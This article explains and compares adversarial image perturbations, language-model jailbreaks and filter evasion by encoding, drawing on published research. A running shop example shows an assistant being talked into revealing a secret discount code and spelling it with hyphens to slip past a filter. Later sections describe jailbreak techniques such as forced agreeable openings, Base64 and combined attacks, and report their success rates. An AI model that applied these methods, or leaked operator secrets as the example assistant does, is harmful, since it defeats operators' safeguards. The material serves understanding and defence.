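# Adversarial perturbations, jailbreaks and evasion by encoding: how three attacks on AI systems differ

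## Three attacks and the part of an AI system each one fools

Adversarial perturbations, jailbreaks and evasion by encoding are three kinds of attack on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, typically an image, that makes a model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output that its developers trained it, or its operator instructed it, to refuse. Evasion by encoding means writing content in a form that an automated filter does not recognise but that the intended reader, a model or a person, can still understand. All three attack a finished system using the content that passes through it, whereas poisoning attacks interfere with a model during its training.

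People often confuse the three attacks, partly because the terms for them overlap. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition of an adversarial example in the literature and defined it broadly as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. That definition could also cover a jailbreak or a disguised message. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use "evasion attack" for attacks with adversarial examples, which need not involve any encoding. A more reliable way to tell the attacks apart is to ask which component of the system makes the mistake.

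### The components and the attacker

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, often with a confidence score. Its developers train it on examples with known correct labels. A language model instead produces free text by continuing the text it receives. A company that builds a product on one usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and the model receives both as a single stream. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, stress that a model has to learn to rank the system prompt above the user, and that nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will.

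Safety training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. Developers usually take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on people's preferences between possible answers, so that it is likely to refuse, for example, a request for help with a crime. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not reliably remove what it learned earlier, which an attacker may still be able to recover.

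A filter is a separate program or model that checks inputs before they reach the main model, or outputs before they reach the user, and blocks or flags some of them. It may simply search for listed words, or it may be a language model instructed to look for harmful material. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can also target a model-based filter. Such a filter may fail on the same inputs as the main model.

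A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. At one extreme of knowledge, a white-box attacker fully knows the model's internals; at the other, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical, since they need only the ordinary interface, and treat white-box attacks as a test of the worst case. The order in which attacker and defender act also matters. A shop that installs a defence and leaves it unchanged has to withstand adaptive attacks, which people design or adjust to beat that particular defence.

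### A shop with three weak points

A hypothetical online shop sells crockery and refunds goods that come back intact. A classifier decides from the customer's photograph whether an item is "damaged" or "intact". A chat assistant built on a language model answers questions. Its system prompt contains a staff discount code, MAPLE, and an order never to reveal it. A filter checks every reply before it reaches the customer and blocks any that contain the string MAPLE.

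A customer who has dropped a jug photographs the pieces, then changes the brightness of many pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The classifier returns "intact" and the shop pays. Another customer asks the assistant for the code and is refused, then presents the request as part of another task, so that giving the code looks like ordinary helpfulness. The assistant complies, but the filter blocks its reply because it contains MAPLE. The customer then suggests writing the code as M-A-P-L-E, and the assistant does. The filter finds no match, and the customer can read the code by removing the hyphens.

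To get the code, the customer needed both the assistant and the filter to fail, but either can fail without the other. When the assistant wrote the code plainly, it failed and the filter worked. The filter can also fail with no assistant involved. If the shop runs the same word search over its product reviews, an employee can get the code past it by posting M-A-P-L-E in a review.

Researchers have built close copies of this assistant. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public web game in which players try to extract a password from a model's system prompt. Players have spent more than 25 years of combined time on it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), by Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, describes a contest in which each team could protect a secret with a system prompt, a filter written in Python and a filter built from a language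 model. Other teams then tried to extract the secret. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that each left the model useful for other purposes. Attackers extracted a secret in only about 4% of their 137,063 conversations, but they broke every defence at least once.

That contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now old models. Serpa and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on a catalogue of 363 models, with a researcher steering an AI agent as the attacker, and obtained the secret from 296. Each capture shows that a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once, but not that the model would reveal a secret with an obvious meaning, such as a database password, or help with something dangerous. They advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce critical rules outside the model. The shop could easily do this by having the checkout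 page verify the discount code without ever giving it to the assistant, so that no request could make the assistant reveal it.

### What has to be true for each attack to succeed

Take the photograph first. Let *x* be the original picture, *y* its true label, *f* the classifier and δ the change that the customer makes. The attack succeeds if

f(x) = y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In words, the classifier labels the original image correctly, the change has size at most ε, and the classifier mislabels the changed image. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways, such as the number of pixels that change or the largest change to any single pixel. A typical limit on the largest change is 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the range.

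The limit ε stands in for the requirement that the true label stay the same. Without it, the customer could send a photograph of an unbroken jug, for which "intact" would be the correct label. The customer would have cheated the shop, but the classifier would have made no error. Gilmer and colleagues object that ε is a poor stand-in for security purposes, because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible. The shop might not look at the photographs at all, or an employee might glance at them and accept any that don't arouse suspicion. The researchers list possible rules for attackers, from changes that no human can detect, through changes that preserve the content, to inputs with no constraint. The small-ε condition is best read as a well-defined test problem that covers only part of what a dishonest customer could do.

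The condition for a jailbreak compares two requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, start from a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, and call it a jailbreak attack when someone submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of an on-topic answer to P. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add a judge J, a person or a program that looks at a response and returns 1 if it meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. With L(P) for the model's response to P, the attack succeeds if

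J(L(P); P) = 0 and J(L(P′); P) = 1.

The judge compares the answer to P′ with the original goal P. If the customer asks for a story about a shop and gets one without the code, the jailbreak has failed. When the attack works, the assistant's answer is accurate, because MAPLE is the code. Wei and colleagues treat this as the main difference between jailbreaks and adversarial examples, since a jailbreak aims to bring out an ability that the model is supposed to withhold, and a perturbation aims to cause an error.

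One reply can't establish the first half of the condition, that the model refuses when asked plainly, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to a version of Llama 2. A second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. It found no successes when the researchers took one answer per request, but when they sampled 100 answers to each request with the same wording, it found at least one success for half of the requests. The exact share is uncertain because some of the sampled answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the researchers had not validated the judge against human labels. Still, "refuses" has to mean "refuses with some probability", and researchers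 ought to report how many times they made each request.

Definitions of "jailbreak" also differ on which outputs count. Serpa and colleagues reserve the term for harmful output and would class the loss of MAPLE as system prompt leakage. Under the broader definition, which covers anything a model was told to refuse, the loss is a jailbreak.

For encoding, let *g* be the filter, *c* the content, *e* a way of rewriting it and *r* a reader. The attack succeeds if

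g(c) = block, g(e(c)) = pass, and r(e(c)) = c for some reader r.

Without the last clause the condition would be trivial, because random letters also pass the shop's filter but are useless. The cooperating reader may be a person, as with the hyphens, or the language model, when the disguised text is a request that must pass a filter before reaching the model. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the illegal streaming of boxing matches, where the sender crops or re-films the video to defeat automatic matching and viewers put up with the result because they want to see the fight. They treat this as a perturbation that preserves content, but the changes are large and obvious, and the sender relies on an audience that can still follow the fight.

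### Which component errs, what limits the attacker and who is harmed

| Attack | Component that errs | Limit on the attacker | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The classifier, which gives a wrong label | The change must stay within ε, or at least leave the true label as it was | Whoever relies on the label, here the shop that refunds a broken jug |
| Jailbreak | The language model, which complies | No limit on the wording of the input; the output must meet the goal | The operator, or people outside the conversation if the output is dangerous |
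| Evasion by encoding | The filter, which lets the content through | Some reader must be able to recover the content | Whoever the filter protects |

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, explains why the limits differ. The right label for a photograph depends on the photograph, so an attack on a classifier makes sense only if the picture still shows the same thing. The rule against revealing MAPLE holds whatever the customer types, so there is no natural measure of how far P′ may depart from P, and the attacker may use role-play, flattery or many pages of irrelevant text. Rando and colleagues conclude that the problem has become harder to define and to solve. They also record the opposite view, that jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler to stop, because the defender has one behaviour to prevent in every context, while a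 classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. That view is more persuasive for the shop's code, which is a fixed string, than for "harmful advice", which nobody can write down as one.

In all three attacks, the user may be the attacker, and someone else is harmed. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a model's input to override those of its developer or user. This often harms the user, because a third party can plant the instructions in a document or web page that the user asks the model to read. A jailbreak is defined by its forbidden output, whereas a prompt injection is defined by whose instructions the model follows, so the injected task can be harmless, such as the cheesecake recipe that Serpa and colleagues use as their example.

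### Why the kind of evidence matters

Anyone with the photograph and the classifier can check a perturbation by comparing two labels, and two studies can use the same ε. With jailbreaks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful) depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic on three models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help with the request.

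An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety, though the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates without accounting for the number of attempts to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another. They argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared and the judge measures what the researchers mean by success.

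A fixed string like MAPLE removes much of this trouble, but not all. Serpa and colleagues counted a capture only when the exact secret appeared in a reply, which excludes replies that contained it only in disguised form. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a correct guess by the attacker, which is closer to the condition for encoding because it tests whether a reader recovered the content. If the shop audited the replies that reach its customers with the same word search its filter uses, it would find no leaks, because the filter would already have blocked every reply the audit could detect. Rando and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a defence that contains the judge will get a perfect score from that judge.

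One successful attack is enough to establish a weakness, but a claim of safety has to cover everything an attacker might send. For adversarial perturbations, the pictures within ε of *x* form a bounded set, and a proof can sometimes cover all of them. Nobody has drawn a comparable boundary around the rewordings of a request, and the possible encodings include any that some reader can undo. For jailbreaks and encodings, most of the evidence comes from people or programs that tried for a while, and their failures partly reflect their skill and time. Serpa and colleagues accordingly list the 50 models they tried to include but did not capture as pending, not as secure. Reports of attacks on systems in use can show what attackers bother to do, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. A low success rate in a laboratory, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that found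 nothing, and a year without reported incidents are therefore evidence of different things, even when all three concern the same filter.

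## Experiments on small input changes and the defences against them

### The first experiments

Spammers were disguising suspicious words long before anyone attacked an image classifier. In 2013 two groups of researchers showed how to use a classifier's own mathematics to find damaging changes systematically.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file and turned the counts into a score, where a high score meant "malicious". The researchers computed the gradient of that score, which is how fast it changes as each count rises, and altered the counts step by step in the direction that lowered the score fastest. Removing keywords can corrupt a PDF, so they only added them. Linear detectors,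 which multiply each count by a fixed weight and add up the results, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

An attacker who could not look inside the detector did nearly as well. The researchers collected 100 files, recorded how the detector classified each one, trained a substitute on those classifications and attacked the substitute. Neural networks, which pass their input through layers of weighted sums, at first seemed much harder to fool. Their scores hardly varied around most malicious files, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. The attack became far more effective when the researchers added a term that moved each file's keyword counts towards those of harmless files. Several later defences also looked strong because attacks could not find a useful gradient, and they failed when the attacks were adapted in a similar way.

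Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on images and gave adversarial examples their name. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* such that f(x + r) = l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is a number that is small when the network confidently gives the label *l*, and *c* sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They found a change that was hard to see for every picture they tried. In one test they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label 64 assorted pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 of the brightness range, or less than two levels out of 255.

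They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable. The deliberate changes were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to 0%. A classifier can therefore withstand accidental damage to a picture and still fail on a much smaller deliberate change, so testing it on blurred or grainy photographs will not reveal the weakness.

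### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear classifier. Its score is w·x, the sum of every pixel value times its weight. Adding a change η to the picture moves the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by raising each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering each value that has a negative weight by ε. With *n* values and an average absolute weight *m*, the score then moves by

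ε × m × n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they can shift it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47. If the shop's classifier calls a photograph "damaged" when the score is above zero, a broken jug that scored 30 would drop to −17 and pass as intact, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because most of their contributions cancel. If all the weights were equally large, the typical shift would be only about 0.12.

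In a neural network no single list of weights connects the pixels to the score, but the gradient plays the same part for small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L).

Here L is the loss for the correct label, so a higher L means a worse answer. ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The method needs only one gradient calculation. With ε at 0.25, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. A neural network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the changed pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits, because the originals are almost purely black and white.

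The arithmetic explains why small changes fool linear classifiers, but it is less certain that linearity explains the failures of deep networks. Many deep networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and behave linearly inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced this behaviour along the line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that the two lay in different regions. The network was also less linear in that direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the alternatives. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" among the possible inputs, but later work found them in dense regions. Another theory is that networks rely on faint patterns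 that help to predict the label but that a small change can erase. If that is right, a network that learns to ignore those patterns should lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the defences described below do reduce that accuracy. The fast gradient sign method is useful whichever theory is correct.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

A one-step attack works well only while the loss rises in roughly a straight line. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that this attack caused an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for perturbation limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Raising the limit sixteenfold barely helped the attacker, probably because a long step overshoots the places where the classifier is weakest.

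Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead. It starts at a random picture within ε of the original and calculates the gradient there. It then moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats. In symbols,

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y))),

where *y* is the correct label and Π is the pulling back, or projection. Take a pixel with brightness 120, a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 119 and a brighter value raises the loss every time, it moves to 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The gradient is recalculated at each step, so a pixel can also turn round. The procedure climbs the loss, and the word "descent" survives only because one can equally describe it as going down the negative of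 the loss.

Biggio and colleagues had used the same combination of step and projection on PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out that later researchers attacked image networks by solving the same kind of problem in the same way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this method the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). To see whether the starting point mattered, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar values of the loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about what a gradient search can find, but there could still be an isolated point with a higher loss that no such search would reach.

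### Attacks without access to the model

A customer of the crockery shop can't calculate the gradient of the shop's classifier, but may not need to. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change made to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training a network on each. They then changed every test picture just enough to fool the first network. Only 5.9% of the changed pictures fooled the second network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range, 43% fooled the second network, compared with 2.7% for noise of the larger size. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore usually has to make a bigger change than one who can see the model.

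In a black-box search, the attacker queries the target classifier itself. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can change the picture slightly, see whether the score for "damaged" falls, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the desired answer, such as a photograph of an unbroken jug, and move it gradually towards the photograph of the broken one while checking that the label stays "intact". Both methods can take many queries, so a limit on uploads would make them harder, but it would not stop a transferred example, which needs only one upload.

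An attack on a physical object has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. A common solution is to average the gradient over many randomly transformed versions of the picture, so that the final change works for most of them. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used a similar idea to design black and white stickers for a real stop sign. Their classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The classifier received pictures of the sign alone, so the experiment did not test a complete driving system, which also uses maps and several frames. The stickers were also plainly visible, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it up without any knowledge of machine learning.

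### Training on the attacker's examples

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step method, and the network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, which is consistent with the linear argument. However, Mądry and colleagues later found that when ε is large, a network trained on one-step examples can learn to resist only those and remain defenceless against projected gradient descent.

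Their own version states the goal as a contest between two sides:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part, the attack, searches for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for the current weights θ. The outer part, the training, searches for weights that keep this worst loss small. In practice, the program takes a batch of pictures, runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each, and then adjusts the weights using the changed pictures and their original labels. With seven attack steps, as in the paper's main experiment, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

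On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and lorries, the trained network labelled 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. It scored 56.1% under the weaker one-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated the strength of the defence. When the altered pictures were made using a separately trained copy of the network, it labelled 64.2% correctly. On handwritten digits, which are simpler, the method kept more than 89% correct under the strongest attack tried, even with a much larger limit on the changes. Small networks could not learn the task and gave every picture the same label.

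Adversarial training also reduced the network's accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The error rate therefore more than doubled, from 4.8% to 12.7%. With such a classifier, the shop would reject more honest claims every day to resist an attack that might be rare.

### How published defences failed

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly when an attacker alters them within the agreed limit. An experiment gives only an upper bound on it, because a better attack might still lower the number. In the years after 2013, many researchers concluded that a defence was strong when they had tested it only with a weak attack.

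Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and whose designers claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, one of the other two defences, kept an accuracy of 47%.

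Suppose that the shop rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying a photograph. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent makes no progress. But the photograph is no safer, because a pixel at 110 rounds to 96 and a pixel at 113 rounds to 128, so a change of three levels can become a change of 32. Athalye and colleagues overcame such defences by applying the rounding when they computed the classifier's answer but ignoring it when they computed the gradient. The resulting direction is only approximately right, but it is good enough over many steps. When a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

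They also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who cannot. Success should rise with ε and reach 100% when the size of the change is unlimited. Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier could have scored that well against a full-strength attack.

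The obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defences adaptively, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to about that of a model with no defence. Many designers had reused an attack built for a different defence, or had used one that maximised a quantity that did not reliably correspond to a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to show a variety of ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose them before they knew the outcome, and every team of designers that replied accepted that the attack worked.

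"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. The evidence for a defence therefore depends on who has tried to break it. Researchers trust adversarial training more than its rivals largely because many capable people have attacked it and its accuracy under attack has fallen only slightly.

### Why detection is no easier than resistance

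Some defences try to detect and reject altered photographs instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 also included detectors. One effective method is to alter a picture until the network's internal values match those for an ordinary picture from another category. A detector that inspects those values then has little evidence of the alteration.

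Florian Tramèr showed in 2022, with a short argument, that the difficulty is general. Suppose that a detector and a classifier together accept and correctly label every ordinary photograph, and either reject or correctly label any picture within ε of one. They can be used to build a new classifier that never rejects. Given a picture *z*, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If *z* is an ordinary photograph *x* changed by at most ε/2, the search will succeed, because *x* is within ε/2 of *z* and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label is correct.

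A perfect detector at 8/255 would thus imply a perfect classifier at 4/255. The search would take far too long to run, so detection might still be easier than classification for a computer with limited time. The argument is still useful for checking published claims. If a detector's reported performance implies a classifier much better than any yet built, the most likely explanation is that the detector's designers did not attack it hard enough.

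### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to measure progress on equal terms. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and limits the kinds of defence it considers to make a standard test more likely to be reliable. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The best robust accuracies as of July 2026 were as follows:

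| Test pictures | Limit on each value | Robust accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy on unchanged pictures | Best ordinary model on unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 record has risen by almost 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than theirs. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the best one still fails on a quarter of these very small images. Network size matters a great deal. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compared defences from 2025 and 2026 on a network with far fewer layers than the record holder, and the defences it lists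 kept only about 48–50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the hardest attack.

The last column of the table overstates how much accuracy models lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary models also differ from the robust ones in design and sometimes had more training data. Bunzel therefore matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where every match was direct, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unchanged pictures. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar loss of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 nine years earlier.

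### Tests on current vision-language models

Leaderboard classifiers are small compared with the commercial models that now answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six of these commercial models in the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They could not see inside the models, so they relied on transfer from several public CLIP image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP does the same for text, so a picture can be compared with a phrase. The researchers ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, usually with a limit of 8/255, to bring a picture's list of numbers close to that of a different picture or phrase.

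One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, each altered to make models associate it with the phrase "fake news". Each model was asked five times per photograph whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in 100% of its answers, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models with much confidence. A larger test used 90 portraits of ten public figures, each altered to make models identify the person as one of the other nine. The four models willing to name people failed to recognise the real person in 84–96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22–54%, so hiding what a picture shows is evidently easier than making a model see something specific.

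The researchers chose their source and target pictures by hand, which may have raised the success rates. But they used no method newer than 2017, and a real attacker could try several versions in private and publish only the one that worked. The results show that these models still have the weakness despite their scale and general ability, but not how often altered pictures fool them in ordinary use.

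Safety training does little against these attacks, because the models did nothing that it teaches them to refuse. They answered honestly about what they took the picture to show. Zhang and colleagues also note that perturbations that cause misrecognition transfer more reliably between models than pictures designed as jailbreaks, which they attribute to low-level visual features that different models share. A developer who wants to stop such attacks therefore has to improve the model's vision or check the picture by some other means. Printed text provides one such check, because the models read it well. The researchers had to raise the perturbation limit to 32/255 before they could make packets of medicine pass for other products. Reverse image search was less dependable, since some of the altered portraits also misled Google, Yandex and Bing.

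### What a fixed size limit makes measurable and what it leaves out

A fixed limit on the size of the input change lets researchers compare results from 2017 and 2026. It also allows for methods such as randomised smoothing, which is proven to resist changes up to a certain size.

A model that resists one kind of small change may not resist another. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel preserves its content but can change the brightness along a sharp edge by far more than 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against changes capped at each pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured differently, for instance by their total size. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing tool, argues for attacking each model under several measures, because testing under only one can miss the model's worst failures. Even several measures would not cover the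 stickers on the stop sign or suit the PDF files, which an attacker may change as much as they like provided the files still work.

Robust accuracy is also an average over test pictures that the attacker did not choose, whereas the shop's customer can photograph the broken jug again. If the shop's classifier were as robust as the CIFAR-10 record holder, an attacker with full knowledge of it would succeed with about 25% of photographs. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of five photographs would work is 1 − 0.7528^5, or about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because pictures of the same jug are so alike. The shop could reduce it further by accepting only one photograph per claim, or by asking for the jug back.

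## Experiments on jailbreaks and on training models to refuse

### Two explanations of why safety training fails

People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, mostly as unconnected tricks. In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two general reasons why jailbreaks work and used those reasons to design new ones.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. A language model learns to continue ordinary text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a customer asks the crockery shop's assistant for the discount code and tells it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction about the opening phrase is harmless, so the assistant's training favours following it. The model then chooses each new word based on the words before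 it. In ordinary text a refusal seldom follows a cheerful agreement, so the most likely continuation is the discount code.

The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors has this conflict built in. In simplified form, developers adjust the model to maximise

reward − β·KL(new model, original model) + γ·(fit to ordinary text).

The reward is high for answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. KL measures how far the new model's word probabilities differ from the original model's, and β and γ weight the last two terms. Those terms keep the model fluent, but they also keep it close to a model that never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict.

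The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers much more text, and more varied text, than its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it from ordinary web text, but their safety training probably contained few harmful requests written in it.

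To test both ideas, the researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and put them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in 30 ways, including the plain wording. They labelled the replies by hand. To test competing objectives, they compared each attack with a near copy that lacked the feature thought to make it work. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when it had to open with enthusiastic agreement, and 6% when it had to open with "Hello!". It answered 25% under rules that forbade the usual words of refusal, and none when the researchers reversed the rules. With 32 requests, the differences amount to only five and eight answers, but both are in the predicted direction. The agreeable opening did not work on Claude v1.3.

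The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, but on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because this weaker model usually could not decode the text. Combining several simple attacks worked much better than any one of them, succeeding on up to 94% of the requests with GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model. At least one of the three best attacks also succeeded on 96% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3, although both models had refused all of these requests in plain wording.

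These results are consistent with the two explanations but do not prove them, because Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific causes insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from another consequence of mismatched generalisation, which is that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training included nothing like the combination. The 2023 results for combined attacks had already suggested this.

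### Experiments without a defined error or a size limit

Jailbreaks, unlike attacks on image classifiers, have neither a formally defined error nor a limit on the input, and Rando and colleagues describe how this affects experiments. Projected gradient descent works on images because the loss measures the classifier's error and pixels can change by tiny amounts. No formula measures harm, and words can't change by tiny amounts. Researchers who automate the search for jailbreaks therefore often maximise a proxy, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated searches did.

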